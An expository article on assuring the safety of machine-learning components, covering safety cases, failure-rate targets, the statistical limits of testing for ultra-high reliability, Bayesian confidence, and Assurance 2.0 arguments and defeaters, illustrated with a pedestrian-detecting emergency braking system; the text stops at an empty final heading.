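# Combining Probability and Logical Argument in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning Components

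## Safety cases, failure rates and machine-learning components

Safety assurance is the engineering work of justifying, before a system goes into service, the belief that it will rarely or never cause harm. Regulators ask for this justification for airliners, nuclear reactors and other equipment whose failure can kill. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat "rarely" as a quantity, for instance no more than once in a million demands, because risk is the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. If engineers take the severity as fixed, they limit the risk by bounding the frequency.

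The justification has a logical side and a probabilistic side. The logical side is an argument that the evidence supports a set of statements, which together support the conclusion that the system is safe enough. The probabilistic side concerns how often the system fails and how sure anyone can be that the argument is right. Joining the two is awkward even for conventional software, and it is harder when the system contains a machine-learning component (ML component), a part that acquired its behaviour from data.

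A hypothetical car with automatic emergency braking has a camera that sends images to a neural network, trained on labelled pictures to detect pedestrians. When the network detects a pedestrian in the car's path, a conventionally programmed controller applies the brakes. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses a similar braking system as its running example. A demand on the system occurs when a pedestrian is in the car's path, and the system fails if it does not brake in time, whatever the cause. The network may miss the pedestrian or detect her too late, or the controller may not respond to a timely detection.

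The same car can also brake for nothing, because of a shadow or a poster of a person, and the driver behind may run into it. Rueß and Burton point out that a wrongful emergency stop can cause severe harm. Nuclear engineers call the equivalent problem spurious actuation, and designers should minimise it under a principle in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Braking for nothing needs its own target, which cannot be a rate per demand because the event happens when there is no demand. A rate per hour of driving is more natural. Suppose the network examines ten images a second and falsely detects a pedestrian in one image in a million. A car that braked on every such detection would brake for nothing about once in 28 hours of driving. The maker can reduce these false stops by counting a detection only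 when the network's internal score is high, but the car will then miss more real pedestrians.

### The safety case

To get permission to put this car on the road, the makers have to explain why they believe it is safe enough. They do this in a safety case, also called an assurance case, which ONR defines as "a structured argument, supported by evidence". It applies to a stated use in a stated environment. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides it into a claim, evidence and a structured argument. The claim is the statement to establish. The evidence consists of facts about the system's design, development and tested behaviour. The argument connects the two in steps, each of which justifies one claim from evidence, lower-level claims (subclaims), or both.

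A very small safety case for the braking system might look like this, with invented figures:

- Claim: in the conditions where the maker permits its use, the car fails to brake in time on at most 1 demand in 10,000.
  - Argument from the parts to the whole: the car brakes in time if the detector reports the pedestrian in time and the brakes then respond in time.
    - Subclaim: the detector is late or silent on at most 9 demands in 100,000.
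      - Argument from trials to the road: the detector performed well enough in trials, and the trials resemble real driving.
        - Evidence: results of the trials.
        - Evidence: a comparison of trial conditions with recorded traffic.
    - Subclaim: the controller and brakes fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000.
      - Argument from analysis and component records: the program does what its specification requires, and the hardware seldom breaks.
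        - Evidence: verification of the control program, and failure records for the hardware.
    - Sideclaim: nothing else can stop the car braking in time.

The argument from the parts to the whole is close to arithmetic. The chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of the two parts' chances of failing, which is 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. This holds even if the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. But the argument depends on the sideclaim, a condition under which the step is valid. If the driver can switch the system off by leaning on a button, the sum no longer covers every way to fail. Rushby gives a similar example from aviation, in which an engineer who argues that an element is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them must assume that there are no other modes.

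A car that brakes for dummies on a test track will not necessarily brake for people in a street. Rushby calls the step from one claim to the other inductive, because the evidence can strongly support the subclaim without proving it. A reviewer would look here for defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt, such as the discovery that every trial took place in dry weather. Most of the difficulty with ML components arises in steps like this one.

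Real cases are much larger, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. Rushby describes two common notations, Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which differ mainly in the shapes of their boxes, the direction of their arrows and how much explanation the author attaches to each step. The diagram does not have to be a tree, since one piece of evidence can support several steps.

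Aviation regulators rely largely on a list of good practices for software. The guidelines, DO-178C, contain 71 objectives for the most critical software, but no explicit explanation of why meeting them is enough. The evidence for them is historical. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements for it. That record does not cover new kinds of systems, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians, so their makers have to argue explicitly that their systems are safe.

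A good safety case on paper does not make the plant or the car safe, as ONR notes. Someone also has to do what the case requires, such as cleaning the car's cameras if the argument assumes they are clean.

### How rare failure has to be

The claim about the car used one of the two standard measures, probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a system fails the next time it is needed. It suits equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency brake or a reactor shutdown system. For equipment that operates continuously, such as flight controls, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

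IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses both measures and divides them into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). PR electronics, an instrument maker, reproduces the bands in a reference chart:

| Level | pfd, for systems that act occasionally | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
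| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Demanding protection systems fall in the lower two rows, between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ per demand. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, gives 10⁻⁴, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, as the best pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Under the guide, inspectors start from a pfd of about 3 × 10⁻¹ for a system without a robust justification, which means they assume it works roughly two times in three. The owner has to justify any better figure.

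A pfd is hard to interpret without knowing how often demands arrive. Suppose a reactor protection system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and faces one demand in ten years. On average it will fail once in 100,000 years, or about 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Now suppose, for illustration, that the braking system has the same pfd and each car meets a pedestrian in its path once a week. One car would fail about once in 190 years, but a fleet of 100,000 would have about 520 failures a year. Not all of these would cause collisions, because the driver may brake, but a target for one vehicle still needs checking against the size of the fleet.

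Large civil aircraft have the strictest well-known target. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The corresponding figure is 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones, such as a significant loss of safety margin.

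The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from rough estimates that the British authorities made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for those systems together. Checking every hazard against this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed under it and its accompanying rules have had an acceptable service record, but it does not regard 10⁻⁹ as a goal for the accident rate.

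Much of the safety assurance depends on those accompanying rules. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The calculation covers only what the FAA calls statistically controllable hazards, and the FAA treats mistakes in requirements, design and programming separately. For complex systems, it accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, which means disciplined work on requirements, design and verification, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far beyond any test programme, so an airliner can satisfy a 10⁻⁹ requirement without anyone having measured a 10⁻⁹ failure rate for its software.

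### Chance, confidence and test scores

A figure such as "99.9%" in a discussion of an ML component can mean at least three things, which people often confuse. It may describe how often the system works, how sure someone is of a claim about it, or how well the component scored on a test.

How often the system fails is a matter of aleatoric uncertainty, meaning chance in the world. A neural network will normally give the same output whenever it receives the same image, so the chance comes from which images it receives. Nobody can predict whether the next pedestrian will be a man in a bright jacket at noon or a child in dark clothes at dusk, and the network performs better on one than on the other. The pfd therefore depends on the mix of situations that the car encounters in use, which engineers call its operational profile.

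A given system in a given mix of situations has a true pfd, but the assessor does not know it. Her uncertainty about it is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. More evidence can reduce this uncertainty without changing how often the car fails.

Confidence expresses this second kind of uncertainty as the subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus that probability. In the statement "we are 95% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴", the 10⁻⁴ is part of a claim about cars and pedestrians, and the 95% is the probability that this claim is true. With the same evidence, an assessor may be more than 95% confident in a looser bound, such as 10⁻³, and much less confident in a tighter one, such as 10⁻⁵.

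Confidence in a claim about a failure rate is different from the failure rate itself, so 99.9% confidence does not imply a failure rate of 10⁻³. Suppose a braking system has such a long record that nobody seriously doubts its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻³. It fails about once in every thousand demands, and its failures are scattered across places and years. A newer system has no such record, but its assessors are 99.9% confident that its pfd is at most 10⁻⁶. The newer system very probably almost never fails, but there is one chance in a thousand that the claim is false, perhaps because somebody mislabelled the trial data. The confidence figure does not indicate how high the pfd would be in that case. It might be 2 × 10⁻⁶ or one half, and every car running the same software would share the flaw.

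Nuclear practice keeps the two numbers apart. Unless it states otherwise, ONR takes a failure probability to be a conservative estimate, which it defines as one with a confidence level of 95 to 99%. Analysts who model the risk of a whole plant typically use best estimates instead, so a single protection system may properly appear with two different pfds in two documents. (A confidence level from a statistical test strictly describes how reliable the test procedure is. Reading it as the probability that the claim is true takes a further step, through Bayesian statistics.)

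Accuracy is a different quantity, the share of examples in a test set that the ML component gets right. A test set is a collection of labelled examples that the developers held back from training. Suppose the test set for the pedestrian detector has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 contain a pedestrian, and the detector is right on 9,900. Its accuracy is 99% whether all 100 mistakes are false alarms, in which case it missed nobody, or all 100 are missed pedestrians, in which case it missed one in ten.

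Even the share of missed pedestrians would not be a probability of failure on demand (pfd). A demand lasts for many images, and the car can miss the pedestrian in some of them as long as it detects her soon enough to stop. But whatever hides her in one image will probably hide her in the next. The test images may also show sunny afternoons far more often than cars encounter them on the road.

### Why a learned component is different

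The car's controller was written from a specification, which can require full braking within a set time of receiving a report, and a reviewer can read the program to check that it complies. The detector has no comparable specification. Its developers can write "detect pedestrians", but they cannot list every way a pedestrian can appear in pixels, such as a person pushing a bicycle, a child half hidden by a van or somebody in a carnival costume. Instead, they supply labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs mostly match the labels. They have to test the network to find out what it does with an image unlike any of the examples. Rueß and Burton add that the road is an open environment, meaning that designers cannot describe all its conditions in advance and that conditions change after the design is finished. They also warn that a small change in the input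 can alter a network's output unpredictably.

This removes much of what conventional assurance relies on. Development assurance in aviation depends on requirements that engineers can check for completeness and then compare with the design. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of how a critical component works internally, which they consider infeasible at present for ML, whose developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment. Others try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing, and Bloomfield and Rushby grant that this work has merit when done well. Either way, the car's maker has fewer arguments based on understanding the component to put into the safety case, and has to rely more on observed performance.

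## Why testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability

If the makers of the braking car cannot argue from an understanding of the detector, they can still try to show that the car is reliable by testing it. This is feasible for a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, but not for a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails each demand with probability p, independently of what happened on the others. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants a test that a system with a pfd of p or worse would probably not pass. For 95% confidence, she allows such a system at most a 5% chance of passing. For confidence C in general, she sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solves for the number of tests:

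n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.95 and p = 10⁻⁴, n is 29,956 demands without a failure. For small p, n is close to 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%.

Tests of this size are practical. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The formula gives 4,603 demands for that claim. A test track that staged 100 crossings a day could test the braking car on 30,000 crossings in 300 days.

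*Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence here means only that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5% at most. The formula assumes that the pfd stays constant and that the testers draw their demands at random from the operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and that the test oracle, the person or program that judges each result, must be right. Thirty thousand crossings by one dummy in dry weather would be enough tests for the formula, but they would provide very little evidence about how the system performs on real streets.

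### From ten thousand demands to a billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously, the assessor counts hours of operation. If the failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ requires about 3/λ hours without a failure.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
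|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Even with 1,000 copies running in parallel, testing to the airliner requirement would take centuries. Finishing in one year would take 340,000 copies, all in realistic flight. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that all aircraft of one type together make at most about a billion flights, averaging 90 minutes each. The test would therefore need at least twice as many flight hours as the aircraft type accumulates in its entire service.

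Copies of a program tested in parallel also have to meet different conditions. Identical programs make the same mistakes on the same inputs, so 1,000 copies flying the same route at the same time would provide little more evidence than one. Running 1,000 copies for a month each would not reveal a fault that appears only after a year of continuous operation.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini used "ultra-high" for requirements such as aviation's 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli called systems with fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour ultrareliable. They doubted that testers of expensive systems could often afford more than ten copies, and with ten copies, testing a claim of 10⁻⁷ failures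 per hour takes 340 years.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and argued that the limit on what testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the confidence wanted and how much testing someone can pay for. They objected that others had credited them with a fixed limit, such as a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. A requirement counts as ordinary reliability if a feasible test can demonstrate it, so the boundary between ordinary and ultra-high reliability moves with the cost of testing. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ is ordinary for a shutdown system that engineers can exercise once a minute, but no plausible budget is enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, even though it recognises that such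 tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high levels.

### When the system fails during the test

An assessor who plans to tolerate one failure needs a longer test. The condition must include the probability of exactly one failure as well as none, so it becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − C. For a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, n rises from 30,000 to about 47,400. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test time rises to 4.7 billion hours, or 540,000 years.

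She has to make this allowance in advance. If she plans for 30,000 demands and extends the test to 47,400 only because a failure occurred, a system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ has about a 7.6% chance of passing at one stage or the other, so her confidence is about 92%.

A single failure raises the number of tests needed by 58%, which is less than Bloomfield and Rushby suggest when they call the number needed in the presence of failures "astronomical". The repair has a larger effect. Nobody would knowingly leave a dangerous fault in an emergency brake, and the repaired program is a new program. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make the system worse by an unlimited amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time without a failure. A strict assessor therefore restarts the test count from zero. With a neural network, the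 repair is usually more training, which can change how the network responds to images it used to handle correctly.

### The same limit in Bayesian terms

Unlike the classical calculation, Bayesian statistics takes into account what the assessor believed before testing. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability that a claim about the failure rate is true.

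Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who knows almost nothing and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, her posterior density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). To find the chance of surviving another t hours, she averages e^(−λt) over this distribution and gets

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, she has an even chance of seeing another thousand and about one chance in a thousand of seeing another million.

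This prior also reproduces the classical result, because it makes her 95% sure that λ is below 3/t₀. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the even-chance figure, which puts the test for 10⁻⁹ at about 10⁹ failure-free hours. That is a third of the figure in the table because it gives only 63% confidence in the 10⁻⁹ bound, rather than 95%.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also work out what an observer with real prior beliefs would need. They represent those beliefs with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running a million hours, and the test lasted a thousand. One prior that gives this result has a = 0.11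 and b = 837.2, but an observer with that prior already put the chance of surviving a million hours at 46% before the test began. A thousand hours without failure raised it only to 50%. With a = 0.5, and b chosen to give the same result, she would have started at 49.9%, and larger values of a bring the starting point even closer to 50%.

### Where a strong prior could come from

Littlewood and Strigini devote the rest of their argument to whether anyone could justify such a prior. They start from the premise that engineers who quantify the other risks of an aircraft or a plant should also quantify the risk from its software. They add that software fails because of design faults, and that its behaviour is discontinuous. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, but a program that handles the inputs 30 and 40 correctly may fail on 35. So engineers cannot overload a program in the laboratory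 and infer that it has a safety margin in normal use. Since observed operation adds so little confidence, nearly all of it has to come from other evidence, which they then examine.

One source of evidence is the development method's record. If a method has produced n systems, all of which achieved the required reliability, an observer who began with no opinion about the method should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of also succeeding, which is 92% after ten successes. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed the ten successes. Nobody has a measure of similarity that could settle whether, for instance, an automatic landing system is enough like a fly-by-wire control system, and each success would take an enormous amount of operation to confirm.

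Another source of evidence is mathematical proof, which can show that a program matches its formal specification. But the proof may contain an error, in which case the observer knows nothing about the program's true failure rate. Even a correct proof applies only to a formal description, which may omit something about the real aircraft. Gradually improving a trusted product may not establish ultra-high reliability either, because in some large programs a fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

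Combining these sources helps, but Littlewood and Strigini expect the gain to be modest, because a moderately strong prior followed by a feasible test yields only a moderately strong posterior. They conclude that even if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, nobody would know it was ultra-reliable until it had been in use for a very long time.

The premise about the record of development methods is the weakest, since better records could overturn it. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and found formal methods much improved. But they called it a missed opportunity that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

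### Ways to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reach much the same conclusion. They model software as deterministic and its inputs as random, with a constant probability p of failure per input. If an engineer treats the program as a black box, the test takes too long. The engineer can instead model something of the program's structure or history, but Butler and Finelli argue that every such model contains either a quantity that takes just as long to measure or an assumption that takes just as long to check.

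Accelerated testing is the simplest shortcut. If a mission lasts t hours, the system receives K inputs an hour and each test takes R hours, the expected time to the first failure is RKt/P, where P is the allowed probability of failure for the mission. Butler and Finelli set P at 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. With tests that take a tenth of a second each, the expected time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. Acceleration therefore works for a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly, provided that testers can judge its outputs equally quickly. It does not work for a flight control computer or for a detector that examines ten images a second.

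Cheap computing has changed this part of the argument since 1993. A simulator that ran flight software a thousand times faster than real time on each of 1,000 machines would complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but say that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the simulator and the oracle are completely trustworthy. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the simulator leaves out a kind of turbulence that makes the software fail once in ten million hours. More simulation cannot reduce that doubt, because every run would leave out the same turbulence, so the reliability claim now depends on an argument about the simulator.

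Reliability-growth models estimate a program's reliability from its debugging history. Testers run the program until it fails, repair it and run it again, and the model extrapolates from the lengthening intervals between failures. This assumes that the trend will continue and, in most models, that repairs do no harm. Even then, further testing yields smaller and smaller improvements, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend held perfectly, the developers would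 have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of separately tested components gives a valid estimate of system reliability only if the components fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote, so it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about 3 times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ system failures an hour, even though each version's failure rate is high enough to check with ordinary testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that, without independence, the probability of system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Experiments have found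 that separately written versions do tend to fail on the same inputs.

Testing whether program versions fail independently takes as long as directly testing their joint reliability, which it was meant to replace. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they failed independently, they would fail together at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If they actually fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times more often, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An experiment can reveal strong dependence between unreliable programs, but it cannot establish independence at the level required for an airliner.

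### Why certified aircraft software has a good record

Aircraft software nevertheless has a good safety record, although regulators certify it on the basis of good practice, without a numerical estimate of how often it fails. Littlewood and Strigini quote a draft of DO-178B, an earlier edition of the aviation guidelines, which explains that the available methods for estimating the probability of software errors were not trustworthy enough to base a requirement on. They wrote that, since nobody could prove the low failure probability, regulators had adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

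The good safety record of aircraft does not refute the argument that testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability, because the record accumulated after the aircraft entered service and the argument concerns what anyone could know beforehand. But regulators have approved many aircraft without that knowledge and have seldom had cause to regret it, which would be very unlikely if good practice contributed nothing. Some engineers conclude that probabilities have no place in arguments about design faults. Others, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, cite the impossibility of demonstrating a 10⁻⁹ failure rate to defend the guidelines. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions, because anyone choosing between two sets of practices still has to judge which would make accidents rarer.

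Bloomfield and Rushby answer that before aircraft makers begin testing, they have examined the requirements, design and code closely enough to be confident that the system contains no critical faults, or very few. The tests then probe only the remaining chance that they are wrong, and conservative Bayesian inference can combine the prior confidence with a feasible number of failure-free hours. The makers also initially need assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, rather than for the whole life of the fleet. Experience from that period supports the claim for the next. On this account, the good practices in the guidelines matter because they justify the prior confidence. How much confidence they justify is an empirical question, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to test the theory.

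## Logical soundness and where probability enters the argument

The prior confidence that makes a feasible test useful has to come from an argument about the system, and an assessor has to decide whether that argument is logically sound before she assigns it a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a method for doing this in *Assurance 2.0*. They had seen that conventional safety cases worked poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning, and they thought stricter reasoning was the remedy.

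*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the assessment as a series of layers in a fixed order. The assessor checks the logic and the evidence, then looks for specific objections, and only after that estimates her confidence. A probability calculated at the start would mix flaws in the reasoning with uncertainty about the facts, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

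### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in an argument is deductive if the statements below it guarantee the claim above it. In the small safety case for the braking car, the step from the parts to the whole is deductive, because the car must meet its target if both subclaims and the sideclaim are true. The step from trial results to performance on the road is inductive, because the results make the claim likely but don't guarantee it. *CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on using language models to find flaws in safety cases, describes inductive arguments as typical.

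Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished case to be deductive, or as close to deductive as possible. They think an inductive step either contains a mistake or leaves out a premise, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. The premises missing from the step about trials include the usual conditions for statistical testing and the condition that the tested detector is the same as the one in the car. The case's authors can state these conditions in a sideclaim. It then follows from statistical theory that about 33,300 demands without a failure give 95% confidence in a bound of 9 in 100,000. They also have to add the 95% confidence to the subclaim, because no finite test can guarantee the bound itself.

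The doubt about the trials is now in the sideclaim and is as large as before, but a reviewer has a definite statement to challenge, and the maker has to produce evidence for it. Logically, a sideclaim is one more premise. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because much of the remaining doubt often lies in conditions like these. Authors who do not yet know what is missing can insert an unsupported sideclaim that reads "something missing here" to show that the step is unfinished.

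Assurance 2.0 originally allowed only five kinds of step, called blocks, which leaves authors fewer ways to go wrong:

| Block | What the step does | Example from the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe enough" becomes "fails to brake in time on at most 1 demand in 10,000" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over parts, hazards or periods | One subclaim covers failing to brake and another covers braking for nothing |
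| Calculation | Works out a value from the values in the subclaims | 9 in 100,000 plus 1 in 100,000 |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Performance in trials supports a claim about performance on the road |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a record to a claim about what it contains | Test logs support "33,300 demands in a row without a failure" |

Bloomfield and Rushby later added a sixth block, the exact defeater, for authors who prefer to state the opposite of a claim ("the car is unsafe") and refute it.

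Evidence normally enters the argument in two steps. First, evidence incorporation supports a claim about something measured, and then a substitution turns it into a claim about something useful. Either step can go wrong. For example, the measured claim "The system passed 33,300 tests" is too weak, because almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts the failures. The claim has to be that the system passed them in succession and that no failures occurred.

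Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the second step with bombing raids of the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, which were coming back with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engine rather than the fuselage, because the figures covered only the planes that had returned, and planes with heavy engine damage had not. A carmaker could be misled in the same way by studying recordings that the car saves whenever it detects a pedestrian, because they would leave out the pedestrians it missed.

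### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "Every pedestrian wears a bright jacket, and this child is a pedestrian, so this child wears a bright jacket" is valid but unsound.

In Assurance 2.0, the premises are the individual steps and the evidence. Checking validity mostly means checking the diagram, which software can do. The pieces must connect, there must be one top claim, and every branch must end in evidence or an openly stated assumption. To judge soundness, people must read the written justification for each step and decide whether they believe it. They cannot be certain, so the conclusion is only as credible as the premises.

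### Weighing the evidence

Evidence can be consistent with a claim and still barely support it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle that engineers had validated extensively, but on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the oracle would have the same good record whether or not it can judge test results against the new requirements.

An assessor might measure the strength of evidence E for a claim C by the posterior probability P(C|E), which is how probable she thinks the claim is after seeing the evidence. But the posterior is also high if she already believed the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which show how much the evidence contributes. One of them comes from the mathematician I. J. Good and his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing:

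log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The measure is zero when these probabilities are equal. The evidence multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio.

Imagine two carmakers who each claim that their detector meets its target in rain. One is already 95% confident and runs a trial in dry weather. The other thinks the chances are even and runs its trial in heavy rain. Both detectors pass. With invented figures for how likely each result was:

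| | Dry trial | Wet trial |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim before the trial | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of passing if the claim is true | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of passing if the claim is false | 90% | 5% |
| Posterior probability of the claim | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| Good's measure (logarithm to base 10) | 0.04 | 1.26 |

A rule that accepted any claim with a posterior above 95% would accept the claim tested in the dry trial and reject the one tested in the wet trial. Yet the wet trial multiplied the odds by 18, while the dry trial multiplied them by only 1.1, so the first maker had nearly all of its confidence before the trial began.

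The same reasoning helps in choosing further evidence. The most valuable new result is one that would be unlikely, given the existing evidence, if the claim were false. A second dry trial would raise the first maker's confidence to at most 95.8%, even if it were independent of the first. A wet trial like the other maker's would raise it to 99.7%.

Good's measure is harder to apply when the claim is a bound on a failure rate. A detector with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has a 74% chance of handling 30,000 demands without a failure, but one with a pfd of 9 × 10⁻⁵ has a 7% chance. Both satisfy the claim that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. To estimate P(E|C), the assessor needs an opinion about how far below the bound a good detector's pfd is likely to be. She needs a similar opinion about bad detectors to estimate P(E|not C), and the measure can change a great deal with either opinion.

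Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" and "high". These judgements are mainly meant to make the assessor consider how the evidence would look if the claim were false. Once she has accepted the evidence on its weight, they use the posterior as her confidence in the claim. In the example, she should reject the dry trial on its weight, before the posterior is used.

### Defeaters

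When the people who wrote a safety argument think it is sound, they and their reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector repeatedly misses cyclists in rain. An undercutting defeater shows that the support for a claim is inadequate, for example because every trial took place in dry weather. The claim may still be true, and more trials may be enough to repair the argument. After the recording of the missed cyclists, the maker probably has to change the detector.

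In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) treat undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a premise, as a separate category. An example would be a faulty test-track sensor that recorded late detections as timely.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes what happens when a reviewer attaches a defeater to the diagram. The claim it affects loses its support, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. Somebody then has to investigate. In the car's case, the reviewer may write that every trial took place in dry weather, and the maker may reply with logs showing that sprinklers were running in a third of them. If the reply holds, the defeater is refuted and the claims regain their support. But the reviewer can challenge the reply in turn, perhaps because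 sprinklers do not reproduce the spray from a lorry's tyres.

If the investigation confirms the defeater, the argument must change, and possibly the car too. Until then, the affected claim counts as unsupported rather than false, because trials in dry weather do not show that the detector fails in rain.

Refuted defeaters stay in the file as commentary, so the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for defeaters and emphasizes writing down the reason, especially when someone dismisses a defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

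### When to stop looking

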